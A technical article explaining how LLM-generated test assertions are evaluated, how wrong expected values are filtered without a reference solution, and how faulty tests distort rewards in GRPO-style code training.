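With prefixes from the faulty programs, TOGA produced an average of 111 fault-revealing tests and about 29,100 invalid ones. Its false positive rate of 22.1% implies roughly 100,000 weak tests as well, which make the rate look moderate. Weak tests pass, so developers don't investigate them. They would have to read over 260 failing tests for each one that revealed a bug, and precision reflects that work. A tool could write many fault-enforcing tests without affecting either score.

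NoException found 69% as many bugs as TOGA with twice the precision. TOGA's explicit assertions found 18.2 bugs on average, and only 0.16% of the failures they caused revealed a bug. *Neural-Based Test Oracle Generation* (Hossain, Filieri and colleagues, 2023) reports a consistent result for the original 57 bugs. 38 of them made the EvoSuite prefix crash, so running the prefix without any oracle from TOGA would have found them. Of the other 19, TOGA's assertions found 14 and its expected exceptions found 5.

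Liu and colleagues also made TOGA more useful by ranking the failing tests so that those with unusual errors came first. They measured the effect with Found@K, the number of bugs a developer would find by reading only the first *K* failures for each bug. At five failures per bug, a developer would find about 28 bugs with either TOGA or NoException if the failures were in random order. With the ranking, the developer would find 36.3 with TOGA and 30.1 with NoException.

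The comparison between TOGLL and TOGA has a related problem. Hossain and Dwyer excluded bugs that prefixes found alone, but apparently only when the tool had added no assertion. TOGA left 183 of the 304 relevant prefixes without an assertion, and those prefixes found 36 bugs. TOGLL left only 9 without one, and those found 1. If a prefix crashes on the faulty program before it reaches TOGLL's assertion, the bug still seems to count as found by the assertion, so some of TOGLL's 64 bugs may be crashes that needed no assertion. With crashes included for both tools, the totals are 65 for TOGLL and 56 for TOGA, a much smaller gap than 64 to 31. The problem doesn't affect the bugs found by predicting exceptions, of which TOGLL found 27 and TOGA 5.

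### What happened to 202,475 prefixes

Hossain and colleagues also ran TOGA on 25 Java projects that its training and original evaluation had not been designed around. EvoSuite supplied 223,557 test prefixes; 202,475 needed an assertion and the rest needed an exception check. The researchers assumed the released code was correct, so they counted any assertion that failed on it as wrong.

| What TOGA did when an assertion was needed | Prefixes | Share |
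|---|---|---|
| Expected an exception | 36,949 | 18.2% |
| Added no assertion | 102,606 | 50.7% |
| Added an assertion that failed | 29,883 | 14.8% |
| Added an assertion that passed | 33,037 | 16.3% |

The paper's headline figure, that 47.5% of TOGA's assertions were wrong, covers only the last two rows. It measures how far a user can trust an assertion that TOGA writes. The 16.3% matters more to someone who needs assertions for a whole set of prefixes.

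The error rate also depended on the kind of assertion. Only 9.9% of the assertions that a result was not null were wrong, compared with 74% of the equality assertions. In 93% of the wrong equality assertions, the expected value was 0 or 1. The not-null assertions were the most likely to be right, but they were also the least demanding, since almost any object passes them. Of about 51,000 mutants, TOGA's correct assertions detected only 105 that EvoSuite's assertions had missed.

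The change in test style probably explains part of the difference from TOGA's original scores. TOGA learned from developers' tests, which often check simple values, whereas EvoSuite generates values such as −118.4 and random strings. In their own error analysis, Dinella and colleagues had already found that when the correct assertion was on the list, TOGA chose it 96% of the time for developers' tests but only 31% of the time for EvoSuite's.

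### Assertions newer than the models

Scores may also be inflated because a model was trained on the answers. Defects4J has been public since 2014, so a recent model's training data may include its bugs, fixes and tests. Molinelli and colleagues avoided this by collecting 13,866 assertions that developers had added to 135 Java projects after 1 September 2024, later than the training data of the ten open models they tested, which had 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. For each assertion, the prompt contained the preceding part of the test and the code of the methods it called. Some prompts also included whole classes.

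The best models' answers contained the developer's assertion, or formed part of it, about 30% of the time. Exact-match scores varied more. With the same prompt, two versions of Qwen2.5 32B both scored about 29% on the looser measure, but one scored 21.0% on exact match and the other 5.8%. A difference as small as a missing semicolon can make an exact match fail.

The researchers then measured mutation scores for the general version of that model on four projects:

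| Project | No assertions | Generated assertions | Developers' assertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| twilio-java | 3% | 15% | 25% |
| liqp | 7% | 38% | 42% |
| nfe | 45% | 79% | 61% |
| ladybug | 19% | 41% | 52% |
| Average | 19% | 43% | 45% |

The averages of 43% and 45% are encouraging, and they come from assertions that the model could not have memorised. However, the two averages are close mostly because of one project, nfe. On the other three projects, the generated assertions averaged 31% and the developers' 40%. Adding the generated assertions to the developers' raised the mutation score only for nfe.

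The sample is also much smaller than 13,866. The model generated 79 assertions for these projects, of which 32 didn't compile and 8 failed. The researchers had to discard those 40 before the mutation testing, and calculated the score from the other 39, which they checked by hand and found correct. The result shows that a model's usable assertions can detect about as many mutants as a developer's, but only after someone has removed half of what the model wrote. The model was also given prefixes written by developers, which could include earlier assertions from the same test.

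### Scores on correct code

Molinelli and colleagues removed the problem of memorised assertions, but their mutation scores, like Hossain's 47.5% and TOGLL's 25%, still come from code that was treated as correct. In all three cases, an assertion counts as right or usable only if it agrees with the current program. EvoSuite would score 100% by that standard, and Hossain and colleagues used its assertions as the answer key.

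A benchmark that contains only correct code can't distinguish a model that applies the rule "50 or more" from one that traces `total`, because both give 50 as the expected value for [20, 30]. It may even give the second model a higher score if tracing is easier.

A mutation score doesn't solve this, even though it involves faulty programs. The generator writes its assertions from the original program, before the mutants are created, so the score estimates how well the assertions would catch a later change to correct code. When Konstantinou and colleagues put the mutated code in the prompt instead, all five models accepted fewer correct assertions.

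Whether a tool reads the faulty or the fixed method matters most for tools like TOGLL, which read the full method and learned from assertions that record what code does. Hossain and Dwyer argue that TOGLL's assertions are not regression oracles, because TOGLL never runs the code. But a model can also copy faulty behaviour by reading the code. Their Defects4J experiment doesn't settle whether TOGLL does this, since it reused TOGA's inputs and the paper doesn't specify whether the method in the prompt came from the faulty or the fixed program. If it came from the fixed program, TOGLL could have found bugs by writing assertions that match the correct code.

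### Predicting the verdict directly

In a different approach, the model skips the assertion and instead reads a test prefix and a method and predicts whether the pair should pass or fail. SEER was an early system of this kind. Its creators reported an accuracy of 93%, according to *Insight Into SEER* (Lekan and Choquette, 2023), an attempt to reproduce the result.

In *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction*, Zhao, Tanveer and Zdravkovic (2026) tested SEER on 229,401 pairs from 25 projects that it had not trained on. Its accuracy was 86.7%, but it identified only 2.95% of the failing pairs. Because 9.1% of the pairs failed, a program that always predicted "pass" would have been 90.9% accurate without identifying any failing pairs.

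The paper presents FOCAL, a new system that puts more weight on failures. A pretrained code model turns the prefix and the method into two lists of numbers. A small classifier then predicts the verdict from both lists, their differences and their products. Training gives extra weight to examples that the system classifies poorly, and a second objective trains it to score compatible pairs above incompatible ones.

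| System | Accuracy | Failing pairs identified | Correct when it predicted failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "pass" | 90.9% | 0% | No such predictions |
| SEER | 86.7% | 2.95% | 5.7% |
| FOCAL | 82% | 23.3% | 16.1% |

(The first row and FOCAL's accuracy are calculated from the paper's other figures.)

FOCAL has the lowest accuracy in the table but is the most useful of the three. Of its predicted failures, 16.1% were correct, compared with the 9.1% expected from picking pairs at random. This is a real but small improvement, while SEER did worse than random picking. FOCAL raised about 25,000 false alarms while identifying 4,856 failures, and the researchers consider it too unreliable for practical use.

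FOCAL was 97.7% accurate on programs from the 17 projects it had trained on, so almost all the difficulty lies in moving to new projects. The failures in the two datasets were also made differently. In the training projects, the researchers mutated the method. In the new projects, they took tests that expected an exception and deleted the part that caught it, apparently without changing the method. Identifying these failures means recognising a broken test rather than finding a bug in the code.

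### Questions to ask about a score

- **What made an answer count as correct?** If it had to match a developer's text, the score leaves out equivalent assertions. If it had to agree with the current code, the score applies to regression testing.
- **Could the generator read faulty code?** Anyone who wants to judge new programs needs results for the same generator on correct and faulty versions, with fault-enforcing tests counted separately.
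- **Where did the prefixes come from?** Prefixes from a fixed program or a developer may already contain the input that exposes the bug.
- **Which cases are missing from the percentage?** They may include prefixes that got no assertion and tests that didn't compile. In TOGA's original evaluation code, one test that failed to compile could remove a whole class of tests. When Liu and colleagues corrected this, the average number of bugs found rose from 96.4 to 104.2.
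- **What would a trivial method score?** For bug finding, the baseline is to run the prefixes without assertions. For pass-or-fail prediction, it is to answer "pass" every time.
- **How many failures would someone have to read to find one bug?** Precision answers this directly, and Found@K is more informative when the tool ranks its failures.
- **Could the model have seen the answers?** The tests should be newer than its training data, and preferably the code should be too.
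- **How much do the results vary?** When Liu and colleagues repeated TOGA's original procedure with new prefixes, they found 96.4 bugs on average instead of 57. They suspect that their different hardware let EvoSuite produce better prefixes in the same three minutes.

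## Removing wrong assertions without a trusted solution

Someone without a reference solution can still check each generated test against other material written by models or programmers, such as more answers to the same question, general properties of the result, or candidate programs. This removes many wrong assertions, but only if the other material doesn't share the tests' mistakes.

Suppose a model has written ten candidate programs for `total`. Three are correct. The other seven charge the fee on a basket worth exactly 50, because the model misread "50 or more". It has also written five tests:

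| Test | Expected value | Programs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| `total([10]) == 15` | Right | 10 of 10 |
| `total([100]) == 100` | Right | 10 of 10 |
| `total([12, 18, 21]) == 46` | Wrong | 0 of 10 |
| `total([20, 30]) == 50` | Right | 3 of 10 |
| `total([20, 30]) == 55` | Wrong | 7 of 10 |

Without a reference solution, a tester can see only the last column. The 46 is easy to spot as wrong because no program's output matches it, but the incorrect 55 looks more trustworthy than the correct 50.

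### Voting on the expected output

The simplest filter asks the model for the expected output several times and takes the most common answer. Prasad and colleagues use it in UTDebug, the repair procedure that accompanies their test generator. For each test input, the model reasons its way to an output eight times. UTDebug keeps the most common output if it gets more than half of the votes, and otherwise drops the test. (The paper also gives the threshold as four votes, which would be exactly half.)

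As with DuET's vote, the result depends on how much the mistakes vary between attempts. Suppose the model gets the right total for [12, 18, 21] 70% of the time, and its addition errors produce a different wrong total each time. If the attempts are independent, the right total gets at least five of the eight votes 80.6% of the time. UTDebug drops the test otherwise, so every test it keeps is correct.

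Suppose that for [20, 30] the model misreads the rule and answers 55 in 70% of cases, and otherwise gives the right answer, 50. The wrong value then gets a majority 80.6% of the time and the right value 5.8%, with a tie in the remaining 13.6%. As a result, 93% of the tests that survive the vote are wrong, compared with 70% if the model answers only once. A vote among the outputs of the ten programs also favors the wrong values, with 51 replacing 46 unanimously and 55 beating 50 by seven votes to three.

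Requiring a majority gives some protection if most programs don't share the same mistake. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a string puzzle for which 7% of GPT-4o's programs were correct and 23% shared the same wrong behaviour. Choosing the most common behaviour would select the error, while requiring a majority would select nothing.

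*Consistency Meets Verification* measures the effect of voting on test accuracy. The model writes test stubs, which contain an input and a call but no expected value. It then completes each stub several times, and the most common completion becomes the test. Compared with completing each stub once, voting raised accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points for three models on two sets of hard Python problems. The smallest gain was GPT-5-mini's, from 74% to 77%, and the largest was Qwen3-Coder's, from 60% to 73%. This version keeps one completion for every stub even without a majority, and 23% to 49% of the resulting tests were still wrong.

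### Checking assertions against postconditions

A postcondition is a statement that must be true of every correct result. It can rule out a wrong expected value without determining the right one. DeCon, the filter that Yu and colleagues built for the assertions in their survey of error rates, works in three steps:

1. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 reads the function's description and writes postconditions as Python assertions about the inputs and the returned value.
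2. DeCon checks these against the examples of inputs and outputs in the description, and discards any postcondition that an example violates. HumanEval problems have 2.87 such examples on average.
3. It then checks each generated test's input and expected output against the remaining postconditions, and discards the test if it violates any of them.

The shop's function might get this postcondition:

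```python
assert result in (sum(prices), sum(prices) + 5)
```

It rules out 46 for a basket that sums to 51. For [20, 30] it allows both 50 and 55, so DeCon would keep the wrong test along with the right one. Telling them apart requires a postcondition that includes the threshold, and the model may misread the threshold again:

```python
assert result == sum(prices) + (5 if sum(prices) <= 50 else 0)
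```

This one would discard the right test and keep the wrong one. It would pass the check in step 2 if the description's only examples were [10] and [100], but it would fail if there were an example worth exactly 50. Examples at boundaries are therefore especially useful for this filter.

The paper's summary says that DeCon detects more than 64% of incorrect assertions, but this figure measures something else. Yu and colleagues count a correct assertion that DeCon keeps as a true positive. Their precision is therefore the share of kept assertions that are correct, and their recall is the share of correct assertions that DeCon keeps. The 64% is an average of the precision figures. The share of wrong assertions that DeCon removed has to be calculated from the paper's counts, as in this table for GPT-4's postconditions:

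| Model that wrote the assertions | Correct before filtering | Correct after filtering | Wrong assertions removed | Correct assertions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen | 33.7% | 61.8% | 70.8% | 6.8% |
| InCoder | 19.5% | 48.1% | 76.5% | 9.6% |
| Codex | 50.5% | 71.4% | 61.5% | 5.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.4% | 80.5% | 67.3% | 3.8% |

DeCon removed the largest share of wrong assertions for InCoder, but more than half of InCoder's remaining assertions were wrong because it had generated so many wrong ones. Across all four models, GPT-4's postconditions removed 72% of the wrong assertions and 6% of the correct ones.

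A much worse filter would also have looked better on precision alone. When the researchers skipped step 2 and applied GPT-3.5's postconditions to its own assertions, precision rose from 77.0% to 94.4%, but the filter threw away 79% of the correct assertions instead of 7%. Many generated postconditions are wrong. Of the 671 distinct ones that GPT-4 wrote, 275 failed the benchmark's tests. The examples exposed 194 of these, leaving 81 in use.

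The correct assertions that DeCon discarded seem to have mattered little for finding faults. When it filtered with GPT-4's postconditions, the correct assertions it kept still found 99.3% of the faults that the full set had found in HumanEvalFix, a version of HumanEval with a bug planted in every solution. But the examples in the problem descriptions alone exposed 152 of the 164 faults, so the experiment provides little evidence about subtle ones.

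Both weaknesses in the delivery-fee example also occur in practice. Dai and colleagues report that, for the string puzzle, 73% of GPT-4o's postconditions were equivalent to one that accepted both the correct program and the most common wrong one. In another problem, the solver had to choose at least as many black balls as white ones. A generated program always chose equal numbers, and a separately generated postcondition contained the same mistake and accepted the result.

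### Agreement between programs and tests

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, compare many programs with many tests. The model writes both from the description, and CodeT runs every program on every test. It groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests and gives each group a score:

score = (number of programs in the group) × (number of tests they pass)

It then picks a program from the highest-scoring group. The method assumes that the programs and tests are independent samples and that two wrong programs rarely pass the same tests by chance. *UCoder* (2025), which uses a similar method, states the second assumption as "correctness is singular while incorrectness is diverse".

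One misreading produced seven of the ten programs for `total` and the test that expects 55, so the programs violate both assumptions. CodeT scores the faulty group 7 × 3 = 21 and the correct group 3 × 3 = 9, so it picks a faulty program.

CodeT was designed to choose programs, but *Consistency Meets Verification* uses it to filter tests. It treats the winning program as if it were a reference solution and discards every test that the program fails. In the example, this discards the assertion with the misadded 46, but it also discards the one with the correct value, 50, and keeps the one with the wrong value, 55.

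The paper's score uses the square root of the number of programs, which gives the tests more weight. The faulty group still wins, by 3√7 ≈ 7.9 to 3√3 ≈ 5.2. If the suite had three correct tests of the threshold instead of one, such as tests with the baskets [20, 30], [25, 25] and [50], the correct group would win by 8.7 to 7.9. Under CodeT's original score, the correct group would need six correct threshold tests to win.

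The next table shows how this filter affected tests that had already been through the vote. The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's rounded percentages. LBPP is a set of 161 Python problems written by hand to avoid overlap with older benchmarks.

| Benchmark and model | Test accuracy before | Test accuracy after | Wrong tests removed | Correct tests lost |
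|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench-Hard, Qwen3-Coder | 76% | 91% | 71% | 9% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, Gemma | 51% | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, GPT-5-mini | 72% | 86% | 60% | 5% |
| LBPP, Qwen3-Coder | 73% | 88% | 66% | 7% |
| LBPP, Gemma | 53% | 84% | 81% | 11% |
| LBPP, GPT-5-mini | 77% | 84% | 39% | 4% |

These are good results for a method that needs no trusted code, and the mutation score fell by at most 2 points. But every surviving test passes on the winning program, so the filtered suite can't expose a fault in that program. Any wrong test left in the suite matches a fault in the program and would fail if that fault were fixed. The suite may be useful for judging other programs, if they don't share the winner's faults.

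The quality of the candidate programs mainly affects how many correct tests survive. In the full system, the model also questions and revises each program before the comparison. Without that step, accuracy after filtering hardly changed in most cases, but the filter discarded more correct tests for every model on both benchmarks.

With the strongest Codex model, the program CodeT chose by agreement was correct for 65.8% of HumanEval problems, compared with 47.0% for a program picked at random. One problem had a boundary much like the shop's. A group of 30 programs with the boundary wrong passed 226 tests, while 61 correct programs passed only 218. The correct group won because it had more programs. If the group sizes had been reversed, the faulty group would have won easily.

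With a weaker Codex model, at least one of the 100 candidates was correct for 127 of the 164 problems, but the top group was wrong for 53 of those. Chen and colleagues attribute about a fifth of these 53 failures to causes such as ambiguous descriptions and untested special cases, and the rest to the model not understanding the description. In one failure, the task was to add the first and last values in a list, but the description used confusing notation and the programs in the top group added up the whole list.

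Filters can also be combined. When Yu and colleagues used DeCon with GPT-4's postconditions to remove assertions before running CodeT, the share of correct choices rose by another 4.4 points on average. Some of that gain probably came from GPT-4 being a better model than the ones that wrote the tests, since it was smallest for GPT-3.5, at 1.7 points.

A related filter targets forbidden inputs. *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026) drops a test if it makes many candidate programs crash or if their outputs vary widely. This could remove a test of `total([-10])`, where one program might raise an error, another return 0 and a third return −5. It would not remove either test of [20, 30], because no program crashes and the programs give only two different outputs. The filter can also discard useful tests, because a difficult but legitimate input can produce many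 different outputs too.

### Tests that most accepted solutions pass

Programming-contest sites have thousands of human submissions that passed the original tests. These are weaker evidence than a reference solution, since the original tests may have missed bugs, but they provide expected outputs without relying on a model's reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used such submissions to build new tests for a training set.

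For each problem, a model wrote a program to generate inputs, without predicting any outputs. Up to ten accepted solutions then ran on a batch of 15 inputs. If at least two gave identical outputs for the whole batch, those outputs became the expected values. This keeps the model's miscalculations out of the tests, but some inputs may still be forbidden or too slow to run, and the solutions that agreed may share a bug.

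The researchers therefore ran the new tests on all the accepted solutions and filtered at three levels:

- **Tests.** They removed a test if more than 20% of the accepted solutions timed out on it, or if more than 40% crashed or gave a different output. Limits on how many tests they could remove kept a few bad ones from emptying the suite.
- **Solutions.** An accepted solution that failed any of the remaining tests no longer counted as correct.
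- **Problems.** They discarded the whole problem if more than 25% of its accepted solutions lost that status, or if more than 5% of the submissions known to be wrong still passed.

(These thresholds apply to tests of correctness. The rules for tests of speed tolerate many more timeouts.)

Suppose the ten programs for `total` were accepted solutions, because none of the original tests used a basket worth exactly 50. The correct test, which expects 50, fails on 70% of them, so the filter removes it. The wrong test, which expects 55, fails on only 30%, so it stays, and the three correct programs lose their status as accepted solutions. Since 30% exceeds the 25% limit, the researchers' rules would discard the whole problem. But if eight of the ten programs shared the bug, only 20% would lose their status, and the problem would stay in the training set with the wrong test. The limit on lost solutions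 therefore doesn't protect against errors that nearly all the accepted solutions share.

On a sample of 257 problems, the unfiltered new tests reduced the share of wrong submissions that passed from 8.3% to 2.1% on average, but they also rejected 10% of the accepted solutions. Chambon and colleagues inspected some of these rejections by hand and found different causes. In one problem, the new tests caught 26 wrong submissions that had previously passed, and the three accepted solutions they rejected were faulty. In another, the inputs took so long to process that only 12% of the accepted solutions passed.

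When many similar solutions fail together, they may share a bug or the test may be wrong. Deciding which would require a closer analysis of the solutions and the test, so the rules discard such problems. At this stage, filtering removed 22% of the problems and about 15% of the accepted solutions. There was no fully trusted solution for each problem, so we can't tell from these figures what share of good tests was lost.

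### Measurements of shared errors

All these filters are good at removing scattered errors, such as arithmetic slips, but they can make shared errors harder to notice. The average gains suggest that scattered errors are common enough to make filtering worthwhile. However, the vote can make some correct tests wrong even when the average improves.

*AdverMCTS* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) measures this danger most clearly. Its system searches for inputs on which candidate programs disagree, even though they all passed the tests supplied with the problem, and then has to decide which output is right. On TACO, a collection of contest problems, only 37.9% of the tests were valid when the candidates decided by majority vote, compared with 79.9% when the same language model read the problem description and chose between the competing outputs. Using the model as judge also raised the share of correct final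 programs by about 5 percentage points on TACO and 6 on APPS.

The 37.9% doesn't apply to voting in general, because the system looks for inputs on which the candidates disagree. Some of the difference may also come from the judge's option to reject an input as invalid or ambiguous, which a vote lacks. But the basket [20, 30] is the kind of input the system looks for, and on inputs like it the majority was wrong more often than right.

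A split among candidates is therefore worth recording before filtering. In the delivery-fee example, seven outputs were 55 and three were 50. That split would lead a reviewer to the sentence about the threshold, whereas a filtered suite would contain only the 55. A model can do a first review, as in Li and colleagues' system, but it makes mistakes too. Their system's tests caught 57% of the faulty programs that had passed the supplied tests, but wrongly rejected 16% of the correct ones.

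If all ten programs charged the fee at 50, there would be no split to review. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect an error that every candidate makes. Taking the candidates from several models makes such an error less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Dai and colleagues try to separate the errors by having a model solve a transformed version of the problem, often its reverse. Their tool accepts a program only if the two solutions are consistent. For the shop, the reverse problem could be to find every possible price of a second item when the first costs 20 and the customer pays 50. The correct answers are 25, with the fee, and 30, without it. A program that wrongly charges the fee at 50 is consistent only with 25, so a correct solution to the reverse problem would expose the error.

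In their experiments with three models, programs selected this way were 16% more likely to be correct than programs selected by generated tests, postconditions or reworded descriptions. The method should work best against mistakes in an algorithm, because the reverse problem usually needs a different algorithm. It may not help with the delivery fee, since the reverse problem still contains the words "50 or more". A model that misreads those words again will answer 25, which matches the faulty program.

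## How wrong tests become wrong rewards

When test results serve as rewards, the effect of a wrong expected value depends on which programs happen to match it. For the delivery-fee function, the four classes of test have these effects:

| Class | Example | Correct program | Faulty program | Error in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | `total([20, 30]) == 50` | passes | fails | none |
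| Fault-enforcing | `total([20, 30]) == 55` | fails | passes | false failure and false pass |
| Weak | `total([10]) == 15` | passes | passes | false pass, unless another test catches the fault |
| Invalid | `total([12, 18, 21]) == 46` | fails | fails | false failure |

The last row holds only for this bug. A program with a different bug might subtract 5 from large orders instead of just dropping the fee. It would return 51 − 5 = 46 for that basket and pass. An invalid test therefore denies reward to correct programs and gives it to any program that returns the test's incorrect expected value.

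A weak test does less harm than a fault-enforcing one, because correct programs still receive their reward. Faulty programs that pass it receive the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour either kind.

### When a program must pass every test

Many training systems give a program a reward of 1 if it passes every test for the problem and 0 otherwise. One wrong expected value is therefore enough to deny a correct program the reward, while a faulty program receives it only if it passes every test.

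Suppose 5% of the generated tests are wrong, errors are independent, and a program must pass all ten of a problem's tests to be rewarded. The chance that all ten tests are right is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, so about 40% of correct programs receive no reward. With twenty tests per problem, that rises to 64%. Lowering it to 5% with ten tests would require that only about one test in 200 be wrong.

The 40% is really a share of problems, since a wrong test rejects every correct program for its problem. As with accuracy per task, the result depends on how the errors cluster. Take 1,000 problems with ten tests each, of which 500 tests are wrong:

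| How the 500 wrong tests are distributed | Problems that reject correct programs |
|---|---|
| At random | about 400 |
| Five in each affected problem | 100 |
| All ten in each affected problem | 50 |

In the self-debugging experiments described earlier, 41% to 56% of the generated suites contained at least one wrong expected output. A reward that required passing every test in those suites would have rejected every correct program for roughly half of the problems.

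Clustering reduces false failures, but it can increase false passes if the errors share a cause. If five threshold tests are wrong because of the same misreading, a program written with that misreading passes all of them. The same program would probably fail if the five tests had unrelated arithmetic errors instead.

### Four attempts at the same function

Most of the training experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt *i* earns a reward *r*ᵢ. GRPO then compares the attempts with each other by calculating an advantage for each one:

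*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at `total(prices)`. Two are correct and two have the boundary bug. If the only test is the one that expects 55, the correct attempts earn 0 and the faulty ones earn 1. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct attempts have an advantage of (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1 and the faulty ones have +1. The next table gives the result for this and several other suites:

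| Tests | Scoring | Reward, correct / faulty | Advantage, correct / faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects 50 | either | 1 / 0 | +1 / −1 |
| Expects 55 | either | 0 / 1 | −1 / +1 |
| Expects 50, plus the invalid test | share passed | 0.5 / 0 | +1 / −1 |
| Expects 50, plus the invalid test | all must pass | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Expects 55, plus nine weak tests | share passed | 0.9 / 1 | −1 / +1 |
| Weak tests only | either | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |

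If the reward is the share of tests passed, the invalid test doesn't change the advantages. It halves both every attempt's score and the standard deviation, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change. If an attempt must pass every test to earn a reward, the invalid test makes every reward 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Partial credit gives no such protection against the test that expects 55. Even when the other nine tests are correct, the faulty attempts score 0.1 higher than the correct ones, and dividing by the standard deviation turns that difference into the same advantage as a difference of 1. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of reward errors, explains that a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division. The advantages would then be −0.05 for correct attempts and +0.05 for faulty ones, so the training would still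 favour the bug, but only weakly.

Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies the advantage of a rare wrong attempt that happens to pass a wrong test. Suppose three of the four attempts are correct, the fourth takes 5 off large orders, and the only test is the one that expects 46. Only the fourth attempt passes, so it gets an advantage of +1.73, while each correct attempt gets −0.58.

Groups in which every solution gets the same reward contribute nothing to learning and are common even when every test is right, so some systems filter them out. Gupta and Joshi give DAPO, another GRPO variant, as an example. Such a filter would remove the group in which every solution failed the invalid test, but it would keep the group whose only test expects 55, because the rewards in that group differ.

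### False passes and false failures in generated tests

In *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured both errors for three test writers, including CodeRM-8B, a model they had trained to write unit tests. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the programs for problems from an extended version of HumanEval. The paper uses "unit test" to mean a set of inputs and expected outputs, and a program must produce every expected output to pass.

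| Test writer | False passes, one test | False failures, one test | False passes, 100 tests | False failures, 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.7% | 46.1% | 20.4% | 30.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.1% | 34.5% | 17.2% | 26.0% |
| CodeRM-8B | 11.2% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 22.7% |

With a single test, false failures were more than three times as common as false passes. This is somewhat surprising, because the test writers could see a candidate program and might have copied its bugs into the tests, which would cause false passes.

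In the last two columns, Ma and colleagues combined the results of 100 tests by voting. False failures became less common, because a correct program can fail a few wrong tests and still pass the vote. But false passes became more common, probably because a vote can override the few correct tests that catch a subtle bug. Requiring a program to pass every test would have the opposite effects, and with 100 tests this inaccurate, almost no correct program would earn a reward.

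These error rates are still low enough for choosing among candidates. Using CodeRM-8B's tests to pick one of 100 programs written by Llama 3 8B gave a correct program 72.0% of the time, compared with 53.6% for a random pick. Training requires lower error rates because the model changes in response to the errors.

### Random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed what GRPO does when the rewards contain random errors. Their result depends on a single number, known as Youden's index:

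*J* = 1 − (false pass rate) − (false failure rate)

Perfect tests have a *J* of 1, and tests that accept correct and faulty programs equally often have a *J* of 0. If *p* is the probability that the model answers a given problem wrongly, the analysis predicts that training changes *p* at the rate

d*p*/d*t* = −η × (*J*/σ) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* determines the direction. If *J* is above 0, wrong answers become rarer. If it is below 0, they take over. At exactly 0, the model drifts.

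The size of *J* affects only how fast the model learns, so it should eventually reach the same accuracy as with perfect rewards. With a *J* of 0.5, it needs roughly twice as many steps. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificial errors, and accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of *J*, as predicted.

However, real training runs stop before they reach the eventual result. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model in that experiment scored 20.8 with clean rewards. With a *J* of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false failures and 14.6 when most were false passes. So at the same *J*, false passes lowered the final score slightly more than false failures did.

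CodeRM-8B's rates for 100 tests give a *J* of 0.61, which by this theory would only slow training down. But the theory applies to each problem separately, and *J* can be negative on some problems even when the average is positive. For the two versions of `total`, a single test that expects 55 accepts only the faulty one, so *J* is −1. If 80 problems had perfect tests and 20 had tests like this one, the average *J* would be 0.6, but the model would learn the bug on those 20.

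Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how much the pattern of random errors matters. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP problems, and rewarded each program with the share of its three tests that it passed. In the main experiment, they reversed every test result for a whole group of attempts with probability *q*. This changes every advantage *A* to −*A*, so the average advantage is

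(1 − *q*) × *A* + *q* × (−*A*) = (1 − 2*q*) × *A*

As long as *q* is below 50%, the average still points in the right direction. At tested rates up to 20%, the model's score on held-out problems stayed within 1 percentage point of its score after clean training. It was about 2 points lower at 30% and dropped substantially at 40%. The evaluation used only 90 held-out problems, and the 95% interval at 20% includes losses of up to 2.9 points.

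With *q* at 10%, reversing individual results seemed to do more harm than reversing them for a whole group:

| What the researchers reversed | Final score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 |
| All results for the whole group | 0.883 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.881 |
| All results for one attempt | 0.863 |
| Single results | 0.852 |

Each of the last three rows averages only two runs, so the differences are uncertain. A wrong test is most like the case in the third row, because it affects every attempt in the group the same way.

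Plesner and colleagues also consider errors that go in only one direction. If every correct attempt in a group wrongly fails, or every faulty attempt wrongly passes, all the rewards are equal and the advantages are 0. If both happen together, the advantages reverse. With a false failure rate of *a* and a false pass rate of *b*, drawn independently for each group, the probabilities are:

- (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) that the advantages are right
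- *ab* that they are reversed
- *a* + *b* − 2*ab* that they are all 0

If false passes and false failures were independent and affected whole groups at CodeRM-8B's rates for 100 tests, 65% of groups would have correct advantages, 4% would have reversed advantages and 32% would have zero advantages. Most of the errors would then waste problems without teaching the model anything false. But the two errors are unlikely to be independent, because a fault-enforcing test causes both at once. If every false pass came with a false failure, 16% of the groups would have reversed advantages.

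### Errors that repeat

In all these experiments, the researchers drew new errors each time the model returned to a problem. With *q* at 20%, the reward for a problem is reversed about one time in five, so the correct rewards outweigh the reversed ones. A test that wrongly expects 55 reverses the reward every time. Plesner and colleagues note that their artificial errors don't model persistent blind spots like this one.

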